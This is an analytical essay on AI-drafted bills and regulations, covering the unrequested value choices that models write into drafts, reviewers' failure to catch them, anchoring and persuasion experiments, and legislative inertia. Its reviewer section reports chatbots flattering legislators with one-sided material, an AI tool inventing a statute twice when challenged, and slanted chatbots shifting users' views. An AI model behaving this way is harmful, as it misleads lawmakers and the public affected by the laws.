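Models that adapt so readily to the user might seem to add no values of their own. Experiments by Anthis and colleagues give this view some support, since the agents reliably moved the group's policy towards the preferences of the people they represented. An elected sponsor is entitled to decide what her bill is for, and a drafter who carries out her wishes is doing what Ballou says his House drafters do.

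A sponsor has no wishes on many of the points a bill must settle, as with the 30-day deadline in Porto Alegre. A model can guess what the sponsor would have wanted, but a guess based on a political label may be wrong. For example, a conservative Republican legislator might want strict limits on police searches. If she mentions her party but forgets to mention searches, a model that goes by the label might write the clause a typical member of her party would prefer. The bill would then present someone else's view as hers, and the two views would look similar enough that she might not question the clause.

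Some differences can't come from the user. Mistral Large voted yes on 17 per cent of the Swiss referendums in German and on 82 per cent in Romansh, the country's smallest national language. It refused many of the Romansh questions, but counting those refusals as no votes would only lower the Romansh figure to about 48 per cent, still nearly three times the German one. Anthis and colleagues also found that people represented by Claude Opus 5 had more influence on the outcome than people represented by the other four models, even though the instructions were assigned at random.

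A chatbot's tendency to agree also favours its user. Priestley told McQue that legislators are often building a case for something they want to pass, so a chatbot that validates them will tend to give them one-sided material. A human assistant who wants to keep her job may do the same. Neither does much to help the tenants affected by the landlords' ordinance, who have no part in the conversation.

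Still, a model that follows its users is less likely to write one set of values into every law. Progressive and conservative sponsors would get drafts that differ on the points they mention. The drafts are most likely to lean the same way on points that neither sponsor mentions, such as who has to prove that the rent was late.

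## Why reviewers leave a draft's value choices in place

A clause that requires tenants to prove they paid the rent on time must get past several reviewers before it becomes law, who may include the sponsor, her staff, a professional drafter and a committee. They find many faults in AI-written drafts, but they are best at finding those they can check against a source.

### Faults that reviewers can look up

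John McCullough runs the South Dakota Legislative Research Council, whose legal experts review every bill before it joins the session's list. Hult (2026), in *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern*, reports that McCullough recently asked an AI tool about an obscure legislative issue and got an answer citing a South Dakota law that doesn't exist. When he pointed this out, the tool apologized and attributed the law to North Dakota, which has no such law either.

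McCullough could disprove both answers by checking two states' statutes, but he couldn't use statutes to decide whether the tenant or the landlord should have to prove when the rent arrived. He expects his office to keep the law consistent throughout, and a clause that puts the burden of proof on tenants meets that standard if it uses correct legal language and is in the right chapter. The bill doesn't record whether the sponsor asked for that clause.

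Reviewers can count inaccuracies. The Congressional Research Service found that fewer than 3 per cent of 3,000 AI-generated bill summaries met its standards, as Legis1 reported after a hearing in June 2026. Reviewers can check each summary against the bill, but to count the value choices that nobody requested in 3,000 AI-drafted bills, they would have to ask each sponsor what they had meant, and some sponsors would have had no view.

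Software can do part of the checking. The House drafting office's Comparative Print Suite shows staff how a proposal would change current law and, according to Engadget, returns an error if it can't place a change. It should therefore flag an amendment to a section that doesn't exist, but it would display a correctly placed new rule on the burden of proof without an error.

Kent Roe, a member of the South Dakota House, runs all his bill drafts through the chatbot Grok and repeats a question ten times. If he gets ten different answers, he concludes that the tool isn't working, and if nine are similar, he concludes that it is. This is a sensible way to catch invented facts, and it might also have caught the 30-day deadline in Porto Alegre, which disappeared when reporters reran the prompt. But it misses the value choices that a model makes most consistently. If a model put the burden of proof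 on tenants nine times out of ten, Roe's test would count that as a sign of reliability.

Legislators debate a value choice when it is the main point of a bill, but a choice in a clause that nobody requested, deep in a draft, gets debated only if a reader happens to notice it. One South Dakota bill would have made it a crime not to contact the authorities when someone threatens suicide. State senator Amber Hulse used AI to survey other states' laws, and her research helped the sponsor amend the bill, which then failed over what she called "policy concerns". The criminal penalty was the main point of that bill, so everyone who discussed it had to think about the penalty.

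### The House drafting office in 2026

Politico's August 2026 account of AI-written bills in Congress drew on eight current and former officials who have worked with the US House Office of the Legislative Counsel. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) recounts Politico's claim that the office spends more time fixing AI-drafted legislation than it would need to draft it from scratch. The claim came from one anonymous person who has advised the office on the technology, so it is an informed impression rather than a measurement.

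Reviewers plausibly leave a draft's value choices in place because changing them takes extra work. A drafter who starts with a conversation can find out what the client wants and write that, but one who starts with 20 finished pages has to work out what each clause does, ask whether the client wanted it, and rewrite the clauses the client didn't want.

The office has little time for such conversations. Warren Burke, who heads it, told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that it had prepared 21,484 amendments and 30,494 bills in the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024), almost three times as many bills as members introduced. In his testimony the year before, *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, Burke (2025) reported that the office had 68 attorneys in 2024. That makes about 380 texts per attorney per year, or three every two working days. Many were surely short, but an average of less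 than a day per text leaves little time to ask why a clause specifies 30 days.

According to the March 2026 figures, the office had 78 attorneys, and 58 per cent of them had less than ten years' service, compared with 40 per cent in 2018. The change mostly reflects hiring, as the number of attorneys with ten years or more rose slightly, from about 28 out of 47 to about 33 out of 78. But these longer-serving attorneys also have to train the newcomers, which Burke calls a "training bottleneck".

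AI may explain only a small part of the workload. Members introduced 6,536 bills in 2015–16 and 9,709 in 2021–22, and ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of 2022. In the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025, the office received 5,623 requests, 72 per cent more than the 3,271 it received in the same days two years earlier. Burke did not attribute the increase to AI.

One of Burke's remedies reduces legal review. By April 2025 the office had set up its first "formatting only" track, which formats a client's existing text without any legal review. Burke reasoned that not every client wants a full review, and that the attorneys can then concentrate on those who do. But a staff member could now send a chatbot's bill through this track and get back a text that looks like the office's own work, although no attorney there has considered its content.

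Politico's sources also said that staff who draft with AI know less about their own bills. According to Babel, a Ukrainian news site, people who bring in a document often can't clearly explain what result they want. An attorney who asks such a person whether the bill should cover lodgers won't get a useful answer. The office teaches congressional staff mainly by drafting with them, which used to fill some of these gaps in their knowledge, but Burke said that the excessive workload now limits those sessions.

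The decline in knowledge began long before language models. TaxProf Blog cites research by the law professor George Yin, who found that committees had fewer staff after 1994, especially the House tax committee. He also found that Congress's nonpartisan tax experts moved from helping shape legislation towards estimating how much revenue it would raise. The evidence that AI has made matters worse comes from a few people who spoke to Politico, and the staff they describe might have known just as little about a bill that a lobbyist handed them.

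Like The Next Web, Babel reports no confirmed vote in either chamber on a bill written entirely by AI. But a bill with 30 clauses written by people and three by a chatbot wouldn't count as entirely AI-written, and those three could still contain the most important value choice.

### How a first draft steers the people who read it

A staff member setting a repair deadline from scratch might consider anything from 5 to 90 days. If she starts with a draft that has a 30-day deadline, she is more likely to consider 25 or 40. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of judgments to stay close to the first figure or proposal. A draft can also anchor readers to its omissions, because someone editing a list of protected groups looks mainly at the groups already on it.

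Experiments on writing with AI suggest that the influence goes beyond numbers. Mor Naaman of Cornell University and his colleagues published two of them in March 2026, with 2,582 participants in all. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes how participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote alone, while others got suggestions for finishing their sentences from an AI that the researchers had set up to favour one side. When one participant typed "In my view", the AI continued with the argument that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

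Afterwards, participants gave their own opinion on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who had written with the slanted AI were almost half a point closer to its position than those who hadn't. The shift also appeared among people who hadn't accepted any suggestions. So a staff member who rewrites every sentence of an AI draft in her own words may still have picked up the draft's framing of the problem. About three quarters of the people who got AI suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

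Warning people about the bias did not reduce the shift in their attitudes, whether the warning came before or after they wrote. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, which reprints the study's abstract, adds that live suggestions influenced people more than similar suggestions presented as static text. If this carries over to legislation, the chatbot influences the person drafting with it more than a committee member who reads the finished bill. The committee member is then a somewhat better judge of the bill, but knows less about how it was written.

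An earlier study found much the same. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those given a slanted AI assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that took the assistant's side.

Making a decision is closer to what a legislator does. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, each played a mayor dividing leftover city money among four services. They made a first allocation, discussed it with a chatbot, and then made a final one. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, the same model family that Rosário used, and had hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. The table shows the average change in allocation, in percentage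 points of the budget, for participants whose chatbot had the opposite political leaning.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | –5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | –2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | –6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | –1.8 |

The average Democrat in this group had $100 million to spend and gave education $5.7 million less after a conversation of typically about five messages. The last figure in the Republican column could be due to chance, but most of the other shifts in the experiment were statistically clear.

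The slanted chatbots used the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different things, such as the safety of citizens or the needs of the vulnerable. A fact-checker might have found nothing wrong with either emphasis. About 54 per cent of the people with a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, and it seems to have influenced them as much as those who didn't. That comparison is weaker than the main result because the groups were small and the researchers couldn't assign people at random to notice the bias.

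In another part of the experiment, participants asked the chatbot about obscure topics. On topics that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing, even the neutral version moved both Democrats and Republicans in the liberal direction. Perhaps people liked the policies more once they understood them. Either way, a model can shift opinions even if no one slanted it on purpose.

None of these participants were drafting laws, and they had no colleagues to argue with or angry constituents to face. The researchers measured the effects immediately, and they had deliberately slanted the models more strongly than an ordinary chatbot leans on most subjects. An autocomplete suggestion will probably not change the views of a member of Congress who feels strongly about abortion. But most clauses of most bills resemble the obscure topics that Fisher and colleagues chose so that participants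 would have few opinions about them.

A related problem is that people sometimes defer to automated answers. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in 32.7 per cent of trials where the AI disagreed with them and 0.3 per cent of trials where it agreed.

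Judging faces is very different from reviewing a statute, and people kept their own answer about two thirds of the time. But they had given that answer before they saw the AI's. A reviewer who opens a finished draft usually hasn't decided what the deadline should be, and one whose job is mainly proofreading, as a Transportation Department employee expected, has no reason to decide. Naaman told Science News that he uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

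Reviewers probably defer more to a draft when it is polished. Cary Coglianese told McQue that the speed and authoritative tone of these tools may "seduce" policymakers, and that their answers tend not to show how uncertain they are. After Roe ran a property tax bill by a colleague, John Hughes, through Grok, Hughes told a committee that he was "astounded" and joked that he now sounded almost sensible. The committee still rejected the bill that morning.

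### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how much depends on whether reviewers notice value choices at all. A draft contains n choices, of which a share u are unrequested. Then k reviewers read it one after another, and each has a chance d of catching any given unrequested choice. To catch a choice here means to notice it and make a decision about it, as Rosário did when he kept the relief from water bills. If the reviews are independent, the number that nobody catches is

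n · u · (1 − d)^k

All the numbers below are invented. The draft starts with 12 unrequested value choices, which is 30 per cent of its 40. The first row is for comparison and assumes that the draft also has 12 wrong citations, which reviewers catch far more easily than unrequested choices.

| Chance of catching each one (d) | Left after 1 review | Left after 3 reviews | Left after 10 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
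| 0.9 (wrong citations) | 1.2 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.05 | 11.4 | 10.3 | 7.2 |

Three reviews remove nearly all the wrong citations. They leave about four of the unrequested choices if each reviewer catches 30 per cent, and about ten if each catches 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, it would take 21 reviewers to match three at 30 per cent. A legislature may therefore gain less by adding another committee stage than by giving a single reader the time and the instruction to look for such choices.

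Real reviews aren't independent, mainly because some choices are harder to see than others. If one reviewer misses a clause, the next will probably miss it for the same reason. Suppose six of the 12 choices are obvious and six are obscure, and each reviewer has a 55 per cent chance of catching each obvious one and a 5 per cent chance of catching each obscure one. The average is still 30 per cent, but three reviews now leave 5.7 choices in place instead of 4.1, and ten leave 3.6 instead of 0.3. Nearly all the remaining choices are obscure.

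Reviewers also tend to ask the same questions. In Porto Alegre, three sets of people reviewed the bill for technique or legality, but none had the task of asking whether 30 days was right. Reviewers may also rely on each other. The South Dakota lawmakers whom Hult interviewed were largely confident that the process would weed out errors, because the council reviews every bill and each bill needs several votes. But if a member votes for a bill because the council has checked it, and the council checked only whether it fits the existing code, the member's vote does not add another review.

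Reviewers who use AI can also miss the same things as an AI-written draft. A Republican aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that his subcommittee had used AI to suggest hearing witnesses and help write members' questions. If a model didn't treat lodgers as relevant when drafting a housing bill, a similar model may not suggest a witness who represents them.

Dependence sometimes helps, because a reviewer who discovers one arbitrary deadline may warn her colleagues, who then check all the others. The formula leaves this out, and it also gives a trivial choice the same weight as one that determines who loses a home.

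### Interns, lobbyists and other hidden authors

Even before ChatGPT, legislators rarely wrote their own bills. Roe points out that lawmakers have long taken language from other states or from interest groups, and Calo told McQue that interns write drafts too, which other people then have plenty of chances to edit. In Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that lawmakers now use AI as they used to use staffers, interns and lobbyists, and that humans will still propose, debate and vote on the result.

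They also recall that human review was never very good. A typo in the 900-page Affordable Care Act, the US health care law, nearly brought the law down in 2015, before the Supreme Court excused it. If the many lawyers and staff who reviewed the law missed that, they surely missed some value choices too.

This objection refutes the claim that AI has introduced hidden authorship into lawmaking, but a chatbot's draft may still be harder to review than an intern's.

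If a landlords' association supplied a bill, a sceptical reviewer knows which clauses to check first. A chatbot has no client whose interests would give her a similar hint, and she may not know that a chatbot was involved. Scott Odenbach, another South Dakota legislator, told Hult that he had asked Grok for first drafts of bills but couldn't recall which ones. After Anna Paulina Luna's office left traces of Claude in a legislative document, Luna first seemed to confirm that Claude had at least edited a bill. According to Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’*, she then deleted that post and wrote that Claude had only produced a summary. Many lobbyists' drafts are also unsigned, so the difference is one of degree. Since warnings didn't help Naaman's participants, a "drafted with AI" label might show readers where to look without freeing them from the draft's influence.

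The volume of drafts probably matters more. Schneier and Sanders write that drafting is rarely the bottleneck in passing a law, because amending and bargaining take much longer. But if AI makes drafting even faster, more text reaches those slower steps. An intern who needs two weeks to draft a bill limits how many bills her office can send to counsel. A chatbot removes that limit while the number of experienced attorneys hardly changes, so each attorney has less time per bill and presumably catches less.

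The drafts may also get longer. Schneier and Sanders expect AI to make it easy to write separate rules for dozens or thousands of special cases. They worry that powerful interests will use this for "microlegislation", the political scientist Amy McKay's term for loopholes that may go unnoticed until they take effect. Whoever directs the model would choose those loopholes deliberately. But if the share of unrequested choices stayed the same, a draft with 400 choices instead of 40 would also contain ten times as many unrequested ones, and it would tire its readers sooner.

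Correlation between drafts is harder to judge. If interns in 50 states each had a 30 per cent chance of forgetting lodgers, about 15 of the bills would omit them. A reviewer in one of those 15 states could notice the gap by reading a neighbouring state's bill that included lodgers. If all 50 offices used one model that always omits lodgers, comparing bills would not reveal the omission. Language models probably fall between these extremes, since their outputs are very similar when they have to pick an answer and less similar in the details of a text. Lobbyists who send model bills to many states also produce correlated drafts, but only on one subject at a time.

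The last difference is that a human drafter might be able to explain the purpose of a clause, for example the reason for Porto Alegre's 30 days. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer who runs a technology consultancy, told McQue that nobody can hold an AI to account because it can't explain why it chose its words. That is a little too strong, since a chatbot will readily give a reason, perhaps even a good one. But that reason may have played no part in producing the clause. When McCullough challenged his AI tool about a source, it gave him a second invented law.

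People give unreliable answers too. Interns forget, and a lobbyist may have a reason not to explain. Ward Hussey's method of questioning staff about their policy choices would still expose many choices nobody requested, because a staff member who took a clause from a chatbot without thinking about it would have no answer. The method requires an attorney with time to ask and a client who hasn't chosen "formatting only".

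## How legislative inertia protects an enacted choice

A legislature can correct a clause that its reviewers missed by passing a later law, but often it doesn't. In *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes*, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi (1982) proposed that American courts should help decide when a rule is obsolete. According to the summary in MacIsaac's *Common Sense About the Age of Statutes* (1983), Calabresi blamed legislative inertia, the tendency of legislatures to leave old laws intact after circumstances have changed. He concluded that "getting a statute enacted is much easier than getting it revised".

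An enacted law can be hard to revise, even though revising it usually takes the same votes as passing it did. This is partly because passing the law changes what the people who can block a revision stand to lose.

### Who can block a change

In *Veto Players*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (2002) compares countries by counting the people and bodies who must agree before the law can change. Change gets harder as their number grows, as their views move further apart, and as each body becomes more united. A body whose views lie between those of two others does not make change harder, because it will accept any change that both of them prefer.

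Krehbiel argues in *Pivotal Politics* that the decisive vote in the US Congress is usually the one that overrides a presidential veto or ends a filibuster, rather than the one that gives a bill its majority. In a filibuster, senators prolong debate to prevent a vote, and ending it takes 60 of the 100 senators. As MIT OpenCourseWare presents the model, the median legislator either proposes a bill or accepts the existing law. The senator at the three-fifths mark then decides whether to end debate, the president signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can try to override a veto.

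*Revolving Gridlock*, a book by David Brady and Craig Volden, applies the theory to the minimum wage. In 1977 Congress voted to raise it in steps to $3.35 an hour by 1981. After Ronald Reagan's election in 1980, liberal senators could filibuster a cut, and conservatives had enough votes to sustain his veto of an increase. In September 1988, a majority of 53 senators voted to end a filibuster against a higher minimum wage, but this was seven short of the 60 needed, and the wage stayed at $3.35.

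The theory predicts that under a conservative president, Congress can't change any policy that lies between the positions of the 41st and 67th senators, counting from the left. *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock* (Krehbiel 1996) finds that such gridlock occurs even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. The filibuster explains little about lawmaking before the 1970s, because senators rarely used it then, so the theory fits that period less well.

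### The $60 late fee

Suppose a state wants to lower the maximum fee that landlords may charge for late rent, which is currently $90. The median legislator wants $50. Two other members can each block a bill, perhaps because they chair committees it must pass through. One wants $35 and the other $65, and every member prefers whichever fee is closer to her own figure. The sponsor, who also wants $50, asks a language model to draft a bill lowering the maximum but doesn't specify an amount. The draft sets it at $60, in a schedule at the back, and nobody notices.

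A bill at $50 would have passed. Even the member who wants $65 would have preferred it to $90, because $50 is $15 from her figure and $90 is $25 away. The bill at $60 passes too, since all three members prefer it to $90.

A year later the sponsor reads the schedule and proposes lowering the fee to $50. The member who wants $65 blocks the amendment, because the current fee is $5 from what she wants and the new one would be $15 away. She would have accepted $50 a year earlier, when the alternative was $90. If she proposes $65, the member who wants $35 blocks that. The fee stays at $60 even though a majority of the legislature would prefer $50.

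A bigger slip would have been easier to repair. If the draft had said $75, the $65 member would have accepted any fee down to $55, because $55 and $75 are equally far from the fee she prefers. In general, if the law sets a fee of q dollars, with q above 65, she accepts fees as low as 130 − q. The table assumes that she lets a change through when it leaves her no worse off.

| Fee in the draft | Closest the legislature can later get to $50 | Remaining gap |
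|---|---|---|
| $60 | $60 | $10 |
| $65 | $65 | $15 |
| $70 | $60 | $10 |
| $75 | $55 | $5 |
| $80 | $50 | None |

An unnoticed choice therefore lasts only if it is moderate enough that at least one member who holds a veto is reasonably content with it. Language models plausibly write many such clauses, since they draw on what existing laws usually contain.

The draft could also have included a badly chosen fee, since any fee between $40 and $90 would have beaten the old law. Tsebelis points out that the proposer has the most influence when many alternatives could replace the existing law. A figure that no one notices can therefore vary the most when nearly everyone wants the old law gone.

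The $60 fee would not survive if an election replaced the $65 member with someone who wanted $52. The sponsor could also offer the $65 member something on another bill. In 1988 the Republicans who filibustered the minimum wage bill also wanted the Senate to consider 25 of Reagan's judicial nominees, and they saw a chance to trade one for the other. Legislators also have motives that the model leaves out. A member might let the sponsor correct an honest mistake because she will want the same courtesy next year, or because she doesn't care much about late fees.

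The example isn't specific to AI. If an intern had written the $60 figure into the bill, it would stay in the law for the same reason. AI drafting makes the problem worse only if it puts more unnoticed choices into bills or makes them harder for reviewers to spot before the vote.

### Clauses that nobody reopens

Nobody proposes an amendment to most clauses, so there is none to block. Legislatures have limited time and may not realise that a clause is causing trouble until a group with some influence complains. Even when they reopen a statute, they usually look at only part of it. Porto Alegre's council, for example, amended several articles of its water law but left the one on stolen meters unchanged.

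Suppose a legislature revises a statute every five years and each time closely examines a tenth of its clauses, chosen at random. The chance that a given clause goes unexamined through four revisions is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. In practice legislatures don't choose clauses at random, and the chance should be higher for an obscure clause that has caused no scandal.

Inertia preserves the wording of a law, but its effect can change. By 1988 Democrats were arguing that the minimum wage would have to rise from $3.35 to $4.50 to make up for inflation during the Reagan years. On that estimate it had lost about a quarter of its purchasing power. Conservatives who lacked the votes to cut the minimum wage got a cut in its real value by leaving it unchanged. *Davies in Context*, an article in the Vermont Law Review, describes the same effect on the American workers' compensation laws of the early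 twentieth century. Those laws made employers pay for injuries regardless of fault, but only according to fixed schedules of awards. Legislative inertia froze the schedules, and inflation made them "almost pathetically inadequate".

A draft that sets a fine of $500 and doesn't mention inflation therefore also contains a choice about the fine's future value. At 3 per cent inflation, the fine will be worth about $246 in today's money after 24 years. In the late-fee example, the same inflation would reduce the value of the $60 fee to about $50 after six years, which is what the median legislator wanted, but the value would then keep falling. If the members' preferred fees rose with prices, the member who wants $35 would block every increase until the fee was worth less than $35, some 18 years after the law passed. Gridlock over the minimum wage ended in a similar way in 1989, once the wage had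 fallen so low that a large enough majority wanted to raise it.

### Groups and plans that form around a clause

A law can also create its own defenders. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993), a review of research on how policies shape later politics, describes how benefits give people a reason to organise. After Congress first made pensions for American Civil War veterans more generous, the veterans organised to demand more.

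If a state enacted the exemption for private guards in ChatGPT's gun statute, security companies could hire and train armed guards, and shopping centres could sign contracts with them. A legislator who tried to remove the exemption five years later would then face companies with money at stake and guards worried about their jobs, whether or not they knew that a language model had added it without being asked. The bill relief in Porto Alegre would probably attract no such group, because a household gains from it once, after a theft and a missed deadline, and has no reason to know the other households in the same position.

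Pierson also describes the opposite reaction. The American regulations of the early 1970s applied to companies in many industries, which made executives more aware of their common interests and led them to form or revive business lobbies. A clause that imposes visible burdens on organised people may therefore not last as long as one that nobody feels strongly about.

People who never lobby can still make a law harder to change by planning around it. In the US public pension system, today's workers pay for today's pensioners. Switching to private savings would make one generation pay twice, once for their parents' pensions and again for their own, which made any large privatisation unthinkable under Reagan. Britain's equivalent scheme was much less developed, so Margaret Thatcher's government could privatise much of the country's retirement provision. Pierson calls this "lock-in", meaning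 only that reversal has become very expensive, which is far weaker than value lock-in.

Pierson also warns that such effects tend to take a subject out of politics, because people stop proposing alternatives that have become impractical. Silence about a twenty-year-old clause is therefore poor evidence that people agree with it. He wrote in 1993 that researchers did not know how common these effects were, since they had mostly collected persuasive examples.

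### How often legislatures revise their laws

The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000), citing work by Richard Rose, described most policies as "remarkably durable", though he adds that policies are generally easier to change than the basic rules of political institutions. The word "durable" doesn't specify how often legislatures amend or repeal particular clauses, and good figures on this are hard to find.

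Some enacted provisions last for decades, but legislatures revise other laws soon after passing them. A 1952 US immigration law barred members of a communist party from citizenship, and the bar was still there sixty years later. Britain's consolidated health service law began to gain new sections within a year or two, and Congress changed how it treated Washington, DC in relief funding after one year.

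MacIsaac thought Calabresi had exaggerated the problem. Calabresi argued that law revision commissions, official bodies that recommend updates to old laws, avoid controversial subjects. MacIsaac replied that New York's commission had urged the state to remove sex distinctions from the duty to support a spouse or child. In 1981 it also recommended amending or repealing 31 statutes that discriminated unconstitutionally against lawful immigrants. These examples show that an official body can find bad clauses if that is its job, but also that at least 31 discriminatory statutes had stayed on the books until 1981. MacIsaac added that many statutes are vague enough for courts to keep them up to date without amendment.

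Counting amendments would overstate how open a law's value judgments are to revision. If a legislature amends a 200-clause tenancy law every year but always changes the same ten clauses, the law looks very changeable, even though the other 190 clauses could contain every choice the drafting model made without being asked.

### Regulations and the duty to give reasons

An American agency can change its own regulation without a new vote in Congress, but it has to explain why, and courts can strike down a rule as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if the agency's reasons are inadequate. In *State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court applied this requirement to repealing a rule as well as adopting one. The Reagan administration had dropped a requirement for new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, and the Court held that the agency had failed to explain why it didn't just require airbags.

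Under *FCC v. Fox* (2009), a case about swearing on television, an agency that changes a policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy, but it needn't prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It has to explain more if the new policy contradicts the agency's earlier factual findings or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

This duty can protect a value judgment that a model put in a rule, but it can also expose that judgment to challenge. Suppose Gemini drafts a regulation that gives pipeline operators 90 days to repair a certain kind of leak, and no official considers any other number. A later administration that prefers 30 days would have to publish a proposal, answer comments, justify the new deadline and deal with objections from companies that had hired repair crews on a 90-day schedule. But if a safety group sues over the original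 rule, the agency has to show that it had a reason for choosing 90 days.

Ascher explains why machine-written reasons might fail in court. Under the Supreme Court's test, a rule is arbitrary if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, and language models can make both mistakes. Ascher also argues that even error-free reasons could fail. Agencies have to consider the relevant factors, respond to public comments and keep an open mind on important questions, and officials who only proofread a model's output arguably haven't done these things. Courts have long insisted that responsibility for a policy decision stays with "the agency rather than the computer". Ascher calls the argument that rubber-stamping breaks the law reasonable but untested.

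Some of ProPublica's reporting would help someone challenging a rule. A Federal Transit Administration official predicted that people would eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". If one system writes the reasons for a rule and another checks them, it is hard to tell which official considered the problem. The Transportation Department had also lost more than 100 attorneys since Donald Trump returned to office, leaving fewer people to test a model's reasoning before a court does.

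But courts mostly judge the explanation that an agency publishes, and they usually presume that officials did their work properly. After the 90-day period had been chosen, a model could write a thorough explanation for it, and a judge might never learn that nobody had considered 60 days. A challenger would need evidence of how the agency had worked, which is difficult to get while agencies don't disclose their use of AI in particular rules. Even with that evidence, a case may not be worth bringing. If a clause costs 500 small companies $2,000 each, their total loss is $1 million, but no single company would spend $200,000 on lawyers to remove it.

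The duty applies equally to AI-assisted repeals. HUD's staff had to give reasons only if they disagreed with a proposed deletion, but *State Farm* requires the agency to give reasons for the deletion itself. An agency that repealed 500 rules based on a tool's recommendations would have to defend each repeal that someone challenged in court, and if it lost, the old rule could take effect again.

Legislatures mostly don't have to give reasons for their choices. Porto Alegre's council never explained why it gave the water department 30 days, and it didn't have to. If an American federal agency had set the same deadline without explanation, opponents would have had an obvious ground to sue. AI-written regulations are therefore more vulnerable than AI-written statutes to legal challenges over poor reasons.

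### A city council, Congress and the UAE

The number of people who must agree to change a law varies greatly between political systems. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) contrasts Greece, where the parliament alone changes the law, with the United States. A city council is closer to Greece. Porto Alegre's council has one chamber, and 19 of its 36 members can probably rewrite the article on stolen meters if the mayor agrees. Change is easier still if councillors form different majorities on different subjects. Tsebelis shows that a fixed coalition makes change harder, because each party in it can block a proposal.

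Agreement is therefore fairly easy to reach in a city council, where a bad clause is more likely to last because nobody notices it than because members can't agree to change it. In Congress, a clause can survive even when a determined majority wants to change it, as the minimum wage did in 1988. If Congress and the Porto Alegre council had each adopted the same unrequested 30-day deadline, and a majority in each later wanted 15 days, only the majority in the council could count on getting it.

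In the United Arab Emirates, the cabinet prepares federal laws, the Federal National Council debates them in a largely advisory role, and the rulers of the seven emirates ratify them. Few bodies can block a change, and if the cabinet and the rulers hold similar views, they would count as nearly a single veto player under Tsebelis's reasoning. A government like this could enact an AI system's mistake in weeks and correct it just as quickly, but an affected tenant or shopkeeper has no opposition party to raise the matter. Tsebelis claims only that a country with a single veto player *may* change its policies often, and it won't if the people in charge are content with the law as it is.

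Legislative inertia depends on the type of law as well as the country. President François Mitterrand refused to sign ordinances proposed by right-wing French governments, so they put the same texts through parliament as ordinary laws, which he couldn't block. Between 1987 and the early 1990s, the European Union passed hundreds of measures for its single market after it stopped requiring every government to agree to each one. Where a drafter places a clause can also affect inertia, as when Porto Alegre's staff moved ChatGPT's text into a law that needs an absolute majority.

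### Whether cheap drafting makes amendment cheap

AI could seem to solve the problem it creates. If a language model can write a bill in 20 minutes, it can write an amendment in two, so legislatures should be able to correct mistakes about as fast as they make them.

Faster drafting does little to help a legislature change a law when the obstacle is a lack of votes. In the late-fee example, the amendment changes a single digit, and any clerk could have drafted it before language models existed. The sponsor still needs the consent of the member who wants $65. The 1988 minimum wage bill needed seven more votes, and better drafting probably would not have supplied them. The US House drafting office already prepares far more bills than members introduce, so the House is not short of text.

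If an amendment in Congress takes two weeks to draft and 50 weeks to get through committees, negotiations and votes, eliminating the drafting time saves less than 4 per cent of the total. In a city council where drafting takes two weeks and agreement takes four, it saves a third. The objection is stronger still for a government with hardly any veto points, such as the UAE's, and for a state legislator with no staff who would otherwise never have written the amendment.

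AI could also make American regulations easier to change. An agency that wants to change a rule has to write a long justification and answer thousands of comments, and that work is a large part of why old rules stay in place. AI could reduce the work considerably, but the agency would then be relying on AI-written reasons to undo a rule that AI had also drafted, and a court might not accept the reasons or the original rule.

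Easier drafting can make amendment harder, because the extra bills take up committee time. If AI doubled the number of bills, a small correction to last year's law would have to compete with twice as many new proposals for the committee's time. The committee could set aside time for corrections, but its members would have to agree to that too.

AI may be more useful for finding bad clauses than for rewriting them. A tool could list every number, exception and definition that a draft adds to the sponsor's instructions, so that she can review each one. If the sponsor of the late-fee bill had seen such a list before the vote, she could have changed $60 to $50 and kept the support of the member who wanted $65. If she had seen it a year later, she would have learned about the fee but no longer had the votes to change it.

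## How courts and other legislatures build on an enacted text

In the gun statute that ChatGPT drafted for Rabanos and Spaić, "carrying" a gun includes holding it on one's person or in a container within easy reach. Suppose a state enacted that statute and the police found an unloaded gun locked in the boot of a car outside a shopping centre. The driver is innocent if those two situations are a complete list, and guilty if they are only examples. No legislator considered car boots, so the first judge to hear such a case has to decide which reading is right, and later judges will look at her ruling. A neighbouring state may also copy the statute.

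### The first ruling and the ones that follow

In *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001), the law professor Oona Hathaway applied the theory of path dependence to common-law systems such as the American one, where lower courts must follow higher courts and every court gives weight to its own past decisions. She argued that each decision makes a similar one more likely. The law changes in bursts, each starting from the existing law. The order of cases also matters, because judges choose between alternatives one case at a time. A judge may well find that the list is complete if the first driver with a gun in his boot is a hunter on his way home, but she may not if he was planning a robbery.

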